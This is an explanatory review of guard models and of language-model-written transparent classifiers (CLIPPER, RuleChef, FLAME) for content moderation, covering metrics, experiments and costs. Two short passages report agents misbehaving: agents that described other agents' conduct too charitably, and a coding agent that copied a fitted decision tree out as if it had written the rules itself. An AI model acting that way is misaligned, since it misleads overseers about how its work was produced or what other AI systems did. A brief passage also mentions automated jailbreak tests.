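# Transparent Classifiers Written by Language Models for Content Moderation

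## Guard models and the transparent classifiers proposed in their place

Content moderation means deciding which posts, comments and messages may stay on an online service, and what to do with the rest. Social platforms use a mix of human reviewers, word filters and statistical classifiers. Companies that run chatbots now also moderate what people type and what the chatbot answers. Many of them use guard models, which are language models that check a piece of text against a policy (the written rules on what is allowed) and return a label such as "safe" or "unsafe".

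Most guard models have billions of parameters, and nobody can trace by hand why one labelled a given post "unsafe". A person can trace the decisions of a transparent classifier because its whole decision logic fits on a page, for example as a dozen if-then rules or a short list of weighted words. People used to write such rules themselves or fit them with specialised algorithms. Large language models can now write them, so a service could in principle use a large model once to produce the rules and then screen its traffic with the rules alone. No published study seems to have tested such a rule set directly against Llama Guard, the best-known guard model, on a benchmark of harmful content, so anyone assessing the idea has to rely on related experiments.

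### From a text to an action

*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) defines the classifier's task as taking a message *x* and a list of rules *r*₁ to *r*ₘ and returning a number *y* between 0 and *m*, where 0 means that the message breaks no rule and *j* means that it breaks rule *j*. Detecting that a message breaks some rule is easier than identifying which one, and a system can do well at the first while failing at the second. Real posts may break several rules at once, so the formulation in *LPG* (2026) requires a verdict and the set of all violated policy items.

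Once a classifier has labeled a post "unsafe", the service still has to decide whether to remove it, issue a warning, send it to a human reviewer or do nothing. If the classifier returns a score instead of a label, the service can tie different actions to different scores, for example removing posts above 0.95 and sending those between 0.6 and 0.95 to a reviewer.

### How Llama Guard works

Meta released the first Llama Guard in December 2023. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) describe further training Llama 2, a general language model with 7 billion parameters, on a small labelled dataset. Meta's in-house red team (staff who probe models for harmful behaviour) labelled 13,997 prompts and responses, about three quarters of which went into training.

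Each check is a single request to the model, in four parts. The first is an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's. The second is the policy, a numbered list of harm categories with a few plain sentences under each on what a message should not do and what it can do. The original list had six categories, including violence and hate, sexual content, and criminal planning. The third part is the conversation, and the fourth is the required output format.

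The model then generates its verdict as text, which training has limited to "safe", or "unsafe" followed on a new line by category codes. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard labels the question safe and the answer unsafe, with the code O3 for criminal planning.

The same step produces the score. Before a language model emits a token (a word or piece of a word), it computes a probability for every token it could emit. "Safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens for Llama 2, so the probability of "unsafe" as the first token serves as a score between 0 and 1, and an operator can set the cut-off to suit the service.

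An operator can also edit the categories, because they are in the prompt. Inan and colleagues trained the model to judge only by the categories listed there. In some training examples they deleted categories that the text did not violate. In others they deleted every category that it did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe". The measured benefit was modest. On a test set from OpenAI, switching to OpenAI's category names raised the score from 0.837 to 0.847, and adding two to four examples per category raised it to 0.872.

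Later versions of Llama Guard kept the same prompt format. *DynaGuard* (2025) reproduces a prompt with categories from S1 (violent crimes) to S14 (code interpreter abuse), plus a fifteenth that the researchers added for their own policy. But the policy has not proved as editable as promised, and it is safer to think of Llama Guard as a classifier with a fixed list of harms. A survey table in *TRACE* (2026) marks Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 as lacking support for custom categories. In a 2026 post, *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community*, the vendor Zentropi reports results from its own benchmark of how closely models follow a given policy. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.045, and the best model scored 0.777.

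### The guard models of 2025 and 2026

New work such as *PGuard* (2026) still uses Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter model from 2025, as a baseline, but it no longer leads. In release figures cited in eesel AI's *Shieldstral*, four newer models score well above it and within 1.6 points of one another: Mistral's Shieldstral, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety.

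Some newer models keep a fixed list of harms and refine the output. Qwen3Guard adds a third label, "controversial", for text that is safe under some policies and unsafe under others, and a strict operator can count it as unsafe. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), also from Alibaba, takes its risk category and confidence from the first token and writes an explanation on request. Because the explanation comes after the verdict, a reader cannot assume that it produced the verdict. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) has only 0.3 billion parameters and generates no text. It scores every label in a single pass, and a few fixed rules then combine the results. One rule labels a prompt unsafe whenever the model detects any category of harm.

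Other guard models accept whatever policy the operator writes. OpenAI released the most prominent of these, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025 in two sizes, 20 and 120 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts it with traditional safety classifiers, which are not given the policy. They learn the boundary from thousands of examples that people have labelled under the policy, and engineers have to retrain them when it changes. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer supplies the policy along with the content and can change the policy by editing a document. The model writes out a chain of reasoning followed by a conclusion. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a similar model, Shieldstral, which takes the policy as a plain question about the content and outputs a score.

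Such a policy is more formal than a page of community guidelines. The sample in *CourtGuard* (2026) assigns label 1 to medical advice that lacks a disclaimer and label 0 to general educational information. In *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, Willner and Chakrabarti (2024) advised policy writers to define each term once, split broad prohibitions into small coded categories, and list what a category excludes before what it includes. They also found that a model tends to assign a text to the first category that fits, so the order of categories matters. A policy that follows their advice is already close to a list of rules in prose.

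OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model's reasoning takes so much time and computation that it is hard to run on all of a platform's content. For its own products, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content gets the slower check. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computation in some recent launches.

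Guard models also struggle with long policies. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models conversations together with policies averaging 16 to 33 rules and asked them to identify exactly which rules were violated. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard got the full set right in 38.6% of cases when the rules were independent, and in 2.0% when the policies contained exceptions and conditional requirements. This is a much harder test than giving a yes-or-no verdict, since a typical case has about six violations. When the researchers asked about one rule at a time and supplied the clauses relevant to it, the 2.0% rose to 42.3%. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in combining rules, which ordinary code does without error.

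### Five kinds of transparent classifier

Each of the following invented classifiers uses three lines to enforce a policy that prohibits only threats of physical harm, and none would work on a real platform.

An **ordered rule list** runs from top to bottom and stops at the first rule that matches.

```
if the text contains "in the game": allow
else if it contains "kill you" or "hurt you": flag
else: allow
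```

Exceptions are easy to express because they go first, but this means that no line can be understood in isolation. Swapping the first two lines, for example, would stop the exception for games from working.

In a **weighted rule set** every matching rule adds its weight, and the classifier flags the text if the total is above zero.

```
+1.1  if a verb of violence comes directly before "you"
+0.7  if the text names a time or place
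-1.5  always
```

Here neither sign is enough alone, but together they add up to 0.3, so the text is flagged. The weights usually come from data. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) adapts its method from a 1999 rule learner. In this method, a rule's weight is ½ ln(*p*/*q*), apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. The training examples carry weights that add up to 1; *p* is the total weight of the violating examples that the rule matches, and *q* is the total weight of the harmless examples it matches. A rule with *p* = 0.09 and *q* = 0.01 gets a weight of ½ ln 9, or about 1.1.

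A **keyword program** is code that matches words or regular expressions, which are patterns of characters.

```python
import re
THREAT = re.compile(r"\b(kill|hurt|shoot)\s+(you|him|her|them)\b", re.I)
def violates(text): return bool(THREAT.search(text))
```

This one flags "I'll shoot you an email". Filters were making this kind of mistake as early as 1996, when AOL's profanity filter kept residents of Scunthorpe from signing up because of four letters in their town's name (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026, *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*).

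A **sparse linear model** adds up weights for a small number of words or other features and compares the sum with a threshold.

```
score = 1.4 × "kill" + 0.9 × "tonight" - 1.2 × "game"
flag if score > 1.2
every other word has weight 0
```

The word "kill" alone is enough for a flag, while "kill the boss tonight, best game ever" scores 1.1 and passes. Each weight in this classifier belongs to a single feature, whereas a rule in the weighted rule set can require several conditions at once. Some methods combine the two.

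A **decision tree** asks a question, and the answer determines which question comes next.

```
Does it mention physical harm?  no: allow
  yes: Is it aimed at a person?  no: allow
    yes: Is the writer quoting someone else?  yes: allow; no: flag
```

All of these classifiers are transparent only while they are small. Kumar and colleagues note that FeatLLM, an earlier system in which a language model writes rules as inputs for a further classifier, typically generates 200 rules for each class. A person can read any one of these rules but can hardly keep them all in mind. The median size of Kumar and colleagues' own rule sets was between 4.5 and 13.5 rules, depending on the setting.

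### Two designs that look alike

The tree differs from the other four examples in shape and, more importantly, because it includes questions that a computer cannot answer by comparing characters. A computer can check that way whether a text contains "kill you", but not whether the writer is quoting someone else. Such a yes-or-no question about a text is called a predicate, and something has to answer it for every post.

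In the first design, which Kumar and colleagues use in their system CLIPPER, a language model writes the classifier but is not used when the classifier runs. A program shows a coding model a sample of labelled examples and asks it to write one rule as a short Python function. The program scores the rule on all the training data, keeps or rejects it, and asks for another, giving more weight to the examples that the existing rules fail to explain. The finished rules run as ordinary code, cost almost nothing per post and give the same text the same result each time. Kumar and colleagues also mention a reason for using such rules that is unrelated to cost. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, its researchers worked with AI agents to write simple regular expressions for sorting messages. The agents could have sorted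 the messages directly, but elsewhere in the same investigation agents had described other agents' conduct too charitably.

The second design keeps the language model. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) uses one to answer ten yes-or-no questions about each text, including whether it targets a protected group and whether the writer endorses the hateful message or only quotes it. The model answers each question in a separate request, without seeing its other answers or being asked whether the text is hate speech. A small decision tree, fitted to labelled data, then classifies the text from the ten answers, which have 1,024 possible combinations. If the model refuses to answer or gets the format wrong, the program uses whichever of "yes" and "no" the model gave the higher probability.

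A moderator who opens such a case can see that the tree flagged a post because the model answered yes to the questions about protected groups and threats. But the moderator can't see why the model answered yes about threats, just as they can't see why Llama Guard reaches a verdict. Running the tree also costs much more, since 10,000 posts need 100,000 requests.

Researchers call both designs "interpretable", but only the keyword program is a transparent classifier in the full sense, because only the last step of the checklist can be inspected. The checklist has the advantage that its predicates can be about meaning, while the keyword program's rules must find some trace of the meaning in the characters. A good result for a checklist is therefore weak evidence about what a keyword program can do.

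### Measuring accuracy when violations are rare

*Recall* is the share of violating items that the classifier flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged items that violate the policy. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags. When violations are rare, a classifier can have a low false positive rate and still have low precision, because even a small share of the harmless items can outnumber the violating items it flags.

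Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts violate the policy, and a classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

The classifier flags 288 posts, of which 90 are violations, for a precision of about 31%. To reach 90% precision at the same recall, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Accuracy is not a useful measure here because a program that never flags anything would label 99% of posts correctly, compared with 97.9% for this classifier.

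*F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is low if either is low. In the example it is 0.46. On a test set with 5,000 violating and 5,000 harmless posts, the same classifier would have the same recall and false positive rate, but its precision would rise to 98% and its F1 to 0.94. Many benchmarks contain a far larger share of harmful text than ordinary traffic, so a high F1 on a benchmark is a poor guide to how many flags will be wrong in use. Some papers report macro F1, which averages the F1 for violating items with the F1 for harmless ones. In the original example it is 0.73.

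*AUC* is the probability that the classifier gives a random violating item a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. It does not depend on the threshold or on how common violations are, so F1 can change while AUC stays the same. Mazzoni and Failla saw a similar effect with Laya, a model that returns probabilities instead of text. Showing it earlier moderation decisions often changed how much it flagged without making it any better at telling harmful content from harmless. AUC suits classifiers that produce graded scores, such as guard models and linear models. A keyword program that answers only yes or no has no threshold to adjust, so it has only one precision value and one recall value. Inan and colleagues use a related measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which does depend on how common violations are.

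A guard model's score also depends on where the test data come from. An in-domain test uses data from the same source as the training data, while an out-of-domain test uses data from a different source. The first Llama Guard had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.945 on prompts from the same collection as its training data and 0.626 on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, though the two sets also differ in what they count as a violation.

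Six test sets recur in the research on these classifiers:

- **HateXplain** holds social media posts that annotators marked as hateful, offensive or normal, with their reasons. Girón and colleagues reduce this to hate against everything else, while Mazzoni and Failla drop the hateful posts and separate offensive from normal, so their results on it are not comparable.
- **Measuring Hate Speech** is a large collection covering many target groups and degrees of severity.
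- **HateCheck** consists of examples that researchers constructed to expose particular failures, for instance on negation and on replies that condemn hate speech.
- **OpenAI Moderation** has 1,680 texts with a yes-or-no flag for each category in OpenAI's own list of harms.
- **WildGuardTest** mixes harmful and benign prompts to a chatbot.
- **XSTest** pairs safe queries with genuinely harmful ones to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

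## Experiments in which language models write the rules

Two teams published detailed experiments in 2026 on language models that write rules. Kumar and colleagues built CLIPPER, and *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) described a system of the same name. They worked with spam, reviews, questions to a bank and court decisions, but not toxicity or hate speech, and used none of the six test sets listed above. We can therefore only infer what their results imply for moderation. *FLAME* (Bakulin, Kopanichuk and colleagues, 2025) came closer to moderation with a filter that blocks banned topics in a chatbot, but its language model wrote example messages, and a simple program extracted the filter from them.

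### One round of CLIPPER

CLIPPER adapts SLIPPER, a rule learner from 1999. SLIPPER uses boosting: it builds a classifier in rounds, each focusing on the training examples that earlier rounds handled badly. In each round, SLIPPER finds a new rule by trying out conditions and counting the examples they match. CLIPPER keeps the rounds and the arithmetic but gets each rule from a language model.

In moderation, each round would start with up to 100 training posts, drawn at random, with higher-weight posts more likely to be chosen. The model would be prompted to write a rule for a large cluster of violating posts and leave the others to later rules. The program would then compute *p*, the weight of the violating posts that the rule matches, and *q*, the weight of the harmless posts it matches. Finally, it would accept or reject the rule and reweight the posts.

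With the small constant included, the weight of an accepted rule is ½ ln((*p* + *ε*)/(*q* + *ε*)), where *ε* is 1/(2*n*) and *n* is the number of training posts. The acceptance test compares the rule with a cheaper alternative, which is to adjust the default score that every post receives. If *P* and *Q* are the total weights of all violating and all harmless posts, the program accepts the rule only when

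√*p* − √*q* > |√*P* − √*Q*|.

The square roots come from the reweighting. If *ε* is ignored, an accepted rule shrinks the total weight of the posts from 1 to 1 − (√*p* − √*q*)², and adjusting the default shrinks it to 1 − (√*P* − √*Q*)². By a standard result in boosting theory, the share of training posts that the finished classifier gets wrong cannot exceed the product of these totals over all rounds. The program therefore takes whichever step lowers that bound more.

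Suppose there are 100 training posts, half of them violating, and each has a weight of 0.01. Then *ε* is 0.005. The model proposes a rule that matches 20 violating posts and 2 harmless ones, so *p* = 0.20 and *q* = 0.02. The rule's weight is ½ ln(0.205/0.025), or about 1.05. The left-hand side of the test is 0.31 and the right-hand side is zero, because *P* and *Q* are equal, so the rule passes.

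The program now multiplies the weight of each matched violating post by e^−1.05, or 0.35, and the weight of each matched harmless post by e^1.05, or 2.86. It leaves the other weights unchanged and then rescales all the weights so that they again add up to 1.

| Posts | Number | Weight of each before | Weight of each after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating, matched | 20 | 0.0100 | 0.0039 |
| Harmless, matched | 2 | 0.0100 | 0.0316 |
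| Not matched | 78 | 0.0100 | 0.0110 |

Each of the two false alarms now has about eight times the weight of a post that the rule caught correctly, so the next sample is likely to include them.

The next rule has to meet a stricter test. Violating posts now hold 0.41 of the weight and harmless posts 0.59, which puts the right-hand side at 0.13. A rule with *p* = 0.06 and *q* = 0.02 would score only 0.10, so the program would reject it even though it matches three times as much violating weight as harmless weight. The program would instead lower the default score by 0.18 and reweight all the posts, so that violating and harmless posts again hold equal weight.

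To classify a new post, the program adds the default score to the weights of the rules that match, and it flags the post if the sum is above zero. A person checking a decision can ignore the rules that didn't match. But every accepted rule has a positive weight, so no later rule can cancel an earlier one. An exception, such as one for news reports that quote a threat, has to be a condition inside the rule that would otherwise flag the post.

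### Results on spam and reviews

Kumar and colleagues tested CLIPPER on five collections of short texts. Two contain spam (text messages and YouTube comments). The other three contain sentences from Amazon, IMDb and Yelp reviews, and the task is to sort these sentences into positive and negative. The researchers used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, an inexpensive model, and repeated each experiment ten times with different training examples.

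In one version, both systems could test only whether a text contained a given word. CLIPPER's average error was 29.3% after 50 training examples and 16.4% after 750, compared with 34.2% and 26.0% for SLIPPER. When Kumar and colleagues let the model write regular expressions for the raw text, CLIPPER's average error fell slightly, to 28.2% after 50 examples and 14.8% after 750. Results differed widely between tasks. The table gives the error in percent after 750 examples, with CLIPPER reading the raw text. HS-Tree is a decision-tree learner that uses word weights, and the last column shows the error from always giving the more common label.

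| Dataset | CLIPPER | SLIPPER | HS-Tree | Always the common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 2.0 | 3.7 | 6.1 | 13.4 |
| YouTube spam | 8.3 | 34.0 | 6.6 | 48.6 |
| Amazon reviews | 19.2 | 29.0 | 29.1 | 50.0 |
| Yelp reviews | 19.6 | 28.8 | 27.4 | 50.0 |
| IMDb reviews | 24.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 | 50.0 |

CLIPPER made about 85% fewer errors on text-message spam than always choosing the most common label would, and about 50% fewer on film reviews. Spammers repeat phrases and ask people to click or call, whereas reviewers can express dislike of a film in many ways. SLIPPER did unusually badly on YouTube spam, where its error rose as it got more data. Without that dataset, CLIPPER's average lead over SLIPPER shrinks from 11 points to under 8, which is still large.

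The table compares CLIPPER only with other readable classifiers, so it does not show how far CLIPPER falls short of a language model that reads each text. Kumar and colleagues report only error rates for these datasets, so a moderator cannot tell whether the 2.0% error on text messages comes from missed spam, blocked personal messages or both.

CLIPPER did much worse when there were many categories and long texts. Kumar and colleagues used it to predict which of 55 medical calculators each patient's note called for. With 3,302 training notes, its best version was right 28.5% of the time, compared with 30.9% for SLIPPER. Guessing would be right less than 2% of the time, so the rules had some predictive value, but the method may be a poor fit for a policy with dozens of categories.

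### Where the advantage comes from

The review and spam collections have been public for years, so the model may have seen them in training. To address this, Kumar and colleagues added 1,138 abstracts of economics papers, labeled by whether the paper used machine learning or AI. The abstracts were older, but their labels became public only after the model's training ended. With 750 examples, CLIPPER's error on the raw text was 6.9%, against 8.4% for SLIPPER. When CLIPPER was restricted to single words, its error was 9.0%, slightly worse than SLIPPER's, although this restricted version was well ahead with 50 examples. On this dataset, the language model's choice of words helped when examples were scarce, but with plenty of examples its advantage came from writing patterns longer than a word.

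A language model needs fewer examples to write a good rule if it has already learned what terms like "creatinine" or "free entry" usually signal. To measure how much this helps, Kumar and colleagues took tabular data, where each example is a row of named attributes such as age and marital status, and replaced all the names with codes such as "a01". Average error over eight datasets rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. SLIPPER, which doesn't use the meaning of names, had an error of 23.1% on the same datasets, so the language model was slightly more accurate than SLIPPER only when it had the real names. Nobody can run the same test on ordinary text, because the words are the data, but the effect may well be larger there.

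Asking for the whole classifier in one prompt worked less well than asking for one rule at a time, as CLIPPER does. On seven tabular datasets, the one-prompt version had an error of 23.9% with 250 training examples and 24.8% with 1,200, compared with 23.2% and 22.4% for CLIPPER. The single prompt contained only 100 examples, so it made little use of the larger training set. The exact formula for reweighting examples mattered less, since a simpler procedure, which deletes the examples that a rule has matched and asks for another rule, did about as well as boosting.

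The choice of language model made little difference. Six models, including a small open one with 9 billion parameters, scored within 1.5 points of one another. General-purpose coding agents built on the strongest models did at best slightly better than CLIPPER, and some of them took a shortcut. In 10 of 24 runs, an agent based on the model Sol installed existing machine-learning software. In one of these runs, it fitted a decision tree and copied its branches out as if-then rules. Someone reading the submitted rules could not have told that a statistical program had found them. When Kumar and colleagues prohibited the shortcut, Sol's error rose from 20.7% to 22.9%.

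### RuleChef

RuleChef uses a language model to write rules as regular expressions. For each label, it gives the model positive examples and counter-examples from other labels, and prompts it to write a set of rules. It discards any rule that is not valid code or that matches arbitrary text. In each round of revision, RuleChef runs the current rules, groups their mistakes by type, and sends the model a sample from each group, along with the rules and their scores. The model can then add a rule, change one, or replace a broad rule with narrower ones.

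RuleChef holds out part of the labelled data and never shows it to the model when asking for a patch. It keeps a patch only if F1 on the held-out data does not fall, or if precision improves. Without this check, the model can write patterns that fit only the mistakes it was shown.

*Using LLMs to write text classification rules* (2025) describes an earlier trial that lacked this safeguard. mySociety, a British civic-technology charity, wanted to sort parliamentary motions by subject. It asked an OpenAI model to keep writing and repairing regular expressions until they made no mistakes on 1,000 training motions. The process got stuck in a loop of overly general rules and finished only after the charity cut the number of categories. It produced 1,500 expressions for eight categories, more than one for each training motion. Measured against labels from a language model, the expressions assigned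 230 correct labels and 41 incorrect ones on 1,000 new motions and missed 73, a precision of 85% and a recall of 76%. The charity concluded that anyone using the method needs a good reason to think that keywords suit the category.

When two of RuleChef's rules disagree, the one with the higher priority wins, and precision on the held-out data settles ties. A rule that was right on both of its only two matches has a precision of 100%, which says little about how it will do on new text. RuleChef therefore uses the Wilson lower bound, a cautious estimate that rises with the number of matches. For a rule with precision *h* on *m* matches it is

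(*h* + *z*²/2*m* − *z*√(*h*(1 − *h*)/*m* + *z*²/4*m*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*m*),

where *z* is 1.96 for the usual 95% confidence level. Two correct matches out of two give 0.34, and 95 out of 100 give 0.89. This caution was justified in at least one case. A rule for quantities had been right on both of its held-out matches, but it also matched case numbers such as 1432/03. Its F1 on the test data was 5.7 out of 100.

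Kovács and colleagues then wrote one sentence of criticism for each of three faulty rules and had the model revise them. For the quantity rule, they told the model never to match numbers of that form. One round of revision took 92 seconds and two requests to the model. The F1 for quantities rose to 35.6, and the scores for the other two criticised rules rose by 3.4 and 0.6 points. The score for demographic attributes, whose rule nobody had criticised, fell by 2.7 points, but repeated runs can differ by about 3 points.

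### Entities fixed by format and by meaning

These repairs were part of RuleChef's main test, finding personal information in decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. Kovács and colleagues divided the information into types that mostly follow a fixed format (dates, quantities and codes such as case numbers) and types defined by meaning (people, organisations, places, demographic attributes and a miscellaneous type). They added the system's components one at a time and measured F1 for each group.

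| Set-up | F1, format | F1, meaning | Rules | Requests to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rules written in one pass | 74.2 | 7.4 | 31 | 8 |
| With rounds of revision | 63.2 | 38.2 | 38 | 12 |
| With the held-out test for patches | 83.5 | 44.4 | 36 | 14 |
| With a coordinating model, 3 rounds | 80.9 | 35.9 | 21 | 19 |
| With a coordinating model, 8 rounds | 81.7 | 47.8 | 9 | 33 |

A model has already learned what a date looks like and can write a decent pattern without much help. Its unaided rules for the other group were almost useless. Revision helped a great deal, but the best result was still 36 points below the best for formats. These are single runs, so the small differences between the last three rows could be due to chance, but the gap between the two columns is far too large for that.

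The learned rules beat every other system on the format group, including the language model prompted directly. The language model did better overall on the meaning group, although the rules had the highest precision. The rules took 0.6 milliseconds per passage, compared with about 1,500 for the language model and 190 for GLiNER2, a small neural network built for this kind of task.

Whether a reliable cue appears in or near the text seems to matter more than whether a category is defined by format or by meaning. Among the format categories, dates had an F1 of 85.1 before the repair, but codes had only 45.4, which is lower than the 53.4 for names of people, a category defined by meaning. Judges write "Mr" or "Mrs" before many names, and a rule built on such titles had a precision of 93%. Another rule found places by looking for "lives in" or "resides in" and was right on all 12 of its matches.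 A list of specific institutions had a precision of only 47%, partly because it contained words like "Parliament".

### The disagreement over Banking77

Both teams also tested RuleChef on Banking77, a collection of about 13,000 questions from bank customers, sorted by what the customer wants. They used the same 200 test questions on five subjects, such as exchange rates and the arrival of a new card. The RuleChef team describes its results as precise but incomplete. Kumar and colleagues found that RuleChef's error rate was about 28 to 30 percentage points higher than CLIPPER's. KR Labs, the company behind RuleChef, gives more figures on its *Benchmarks* web page.

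| Who ran RuleChef | Model that wrote the rules | Rules | Questions labelled | Without a correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KR Labs | Kimi K2 | 108 | 60.5% | 39.5% |
| Kovács and colleagues | Kimi K2 | 126 | 62.5% | 39.0% |
| Kumar and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | often one per subject | about half | 47–66% |

Much of the disagreement is about how to count questions that match no rule. RuleChef gives them no label. According to its paper and web page, the labels it does give are nearly always right, with a precision of 97.6% in the paper and 100% on the web page. Kumar and colleagues assigned the most common subject to every unmatched question, which lowered RuleChef's error to between 35% and 54%. CLIPPER always picks the highest-scoring subject, and its error was 8.0% with 200 training examples.

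But RuleChef also did worse in Kumar and colleagues' tests than in KR Labs' when they counted unmatched questions as errors, as in the last column. Kumar and colleagues ran KR Labs' script with the published settings, but with a different language model and at most 600 training examples, against about 685 in KR Labs' run. With 600 examples the difference in data is small, so the model is the more likely cause. After the first revisions, Gemini usually replaced its rules with one broad expression per subject, whereas Kimi K2 produced more than a hundred narrow ones. RuleChef may depend more than CLIPPER on which model writes the rules, though nobody has run both systems with both models on these questions. KR Labs' figures also come from single runs, while Kumar and colleagues averaged ten.

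This way of counting overstates how well the rules would work for moderation. A post that matches no rule stays up, so a recall of 61% would mean that 39% of violations get through. CLIPPER's result doesn't transfer directly to moderation either. Every question in this test belongs to one of the five subjects, so a forced choice has a fair chance of being right. Most posts violate nothing, and a program that always picked the nearest violation would wrongly flag all of them. Both systems also did worse than ordinary classifiers on the same questions. Kovács and colleagues report 98.0% for a language model prompted directly and 95.0% for a simple classifier that uses a neural network's numerical summary of each sentence, while CLIPPER's best result was 92%.

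The results by subject on KR Labs' page show the same pattern as the court decisions. RuleChef found 95% of the questions about exchange rates, in which most customers use those words. It found 62% of the questions about a card that had not arrived, but only 22% of those from customers who could not send money to a particular person, a problem that people describe in many different ways.

### From bank questions to harmful posts

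If this pattern holds for moderation, model-written rules should do well on violations that contain recurring text patterns, such as scam messages sent from a template, advertisements with a phone number or payment link, and insults that have few innocent uses. They should do badly on harassment without insults, veiled threats and praise for an attack, because these need not share any wording. The text-message results support the first prediction.

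Work on copying a classifier into rules gives some support to the second half. RuleChef can do this using a language model's answers instead of human labels. After 50 answers on the bank questions, it had written 40 rules, which covered about half of the test questions with 96% precision. A platform could use a guard model's answers in the same way, although nobody seems to have published a test of this.

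Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, trained small language models for several classification tasks, including toxicity, and tried to reproduce each model's classifications with a short set of weighted rules. In one version, the rules could test only whether certain words appeared in the text. In the other, they could test whether the model's internal state pointed towards a word, which can happen even when the text doesn't contain it. On average over five tasks, including toxicity, rules with 32 literal words matched the model's classifications 74.6% of the time, while rules with 16 internal signals matched them 91.6% of the time. For toxicity, two internal signals were enough to reach 90% agreement on the data used to build the rules.

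So the logic of the toxicity verdict was short enough for anyone to read, and the hard part was recognising from the text whether the signals were present. Gao and colleagues used a separate neural network with 33 million parameters for that, so the classifier again contained a component that people can't read. The results for their literal-word rules don't show the limit of what CLIPPER or RuleChef can achieve, because a statistical program picked the words and the rules could not use phrases or patterns. The figures also measure agreement with the model, which itself makes mistakes.

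### Studies of harmful content

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked a language model to write executable rules for harmful content and then tested those rules on their own. Several come close, including *CHAIRO* (2026), in which a model writes moderation rules, but in prose for another model to apply. *CHAIRO* criticizes keyword rules for missing harassment expressed through metaphor or euphemism.

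Models also write labelling functions, which are short programs that roughly label training data for another classifier. The prompt in *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (2025) allows each function at most ten keywords or regular expressions, and permits regular expressions only where keywords cannot capture the pattern. *ScriptoriumWS* (2025) includes YouTube spam among its tasks, and its results on film reviews show that model-written rules typically cover more cases but are less accurate. A hand-written function applied to 24% of the reviews on average and was right 70% of the time, while the functions the model wrote from a general prompt applied to 89% and were right 60% of the time. These mistakes are tolerable in a labelling function because the next classifier can average them out, but a moderation rule that acts on its own has no later step to correct them.

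In studies of hate speech, people have mostly written the logic and had a model read the texts. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) turned the definitions behind four datasets into questions with a fixed rule, for instance that a text is hateful if it both targets a group and is abusive. *LLM-Based Feature Generation from Text for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Balek et al., 2025) had a language model devise the features as well, and tested them on five datasets, including hate speech. The features could be used to learn rules and predicted about as well as SciBERT, a neural text model. But a language model also has to extract them from each text, so the method shares the cost and opacity of the checklist design.

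### FLAME, a filter built from a model's own text

Bakulin and colleagues built FLAME for a chatbot that gives medical advice. FLAME checks messages, mainly the chatbot's answers, against a list of banned phrases. The banned topics include terrorism, violence and politics, as well as harmless subjects the chatbot is not supposed to discuss, such as cooking and programming.

To make the list, the team gave an unmoderated version of the language model GigaChat Max examples for each topic and had it generate many messages. A program reduced the words to their dictionary forms, cut the messages into sequences of one to three words, and discarded rare and very short sequences. It then tested the remaining phrases on 20,000 harmless messages and deleted every phrase that caused a false alarm. This last step resembles RuleChef's held-out test, except that it can only remove phrases, not rewrite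 them.

The finished list has about 100,000 entries, and the program blocks any message that contains one of them. On 9,178 test messages, 54% of them on banned topics, FLAME had a precision of 98.7%, a recall of 90.9% and a false positive rate of 1.38%. These figures combine all topics, so they don't show whether the list detects incitement to violence as reliably as recipes. Bakulin and colleagues did not compare FLAME with Llama Guard.

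The precision would drop to about 40% if only 1% of messages were on banned topics. Long conversations also make false alarms more noticeable. With a false positive rate of 1% per message, the chance of at least one false alarm in five messages is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. Checking the user's messages as well as the chatbot's doubles the number of checks and raises the chance to nearly 10%. After the first version went into service, the share of chats with a reported false alarm was about 1.8 times the false positive rate per message. This is less than the formula predicts, which Bakulin and colleagues attribute to people mostly using the chatbot safely.

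FLAME is only partly transparent. A moderator can see which phrase blocked a message and delete it, but nobody can read 100,000 phrases and know what the filter as a whole prohibits. The list also reflects the writing patterns of the model that wrote the examples. The team tested FLAME against automated attempts to get around the restrictions of several chatbots, and it reduced the attackers' success by factors of roughly 2 to 9. It let the fewest attacks through on GigaChat, whose text had supplied the phrases, and the team recommends building a separate list for each chatbot.

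### The cost of writing and running the rules

Writing rules requires few resources in all these systems. A CLIPPER run on a tabular dataset cost about $0.04, compared with $0.39 to $1.02 for several of the general-purpose coding agents. RuleChef needed fewer than 20 requests and about 12 minutes for the court decisions. Building FLAME's list took a few hours on one processor and required access to a language model.

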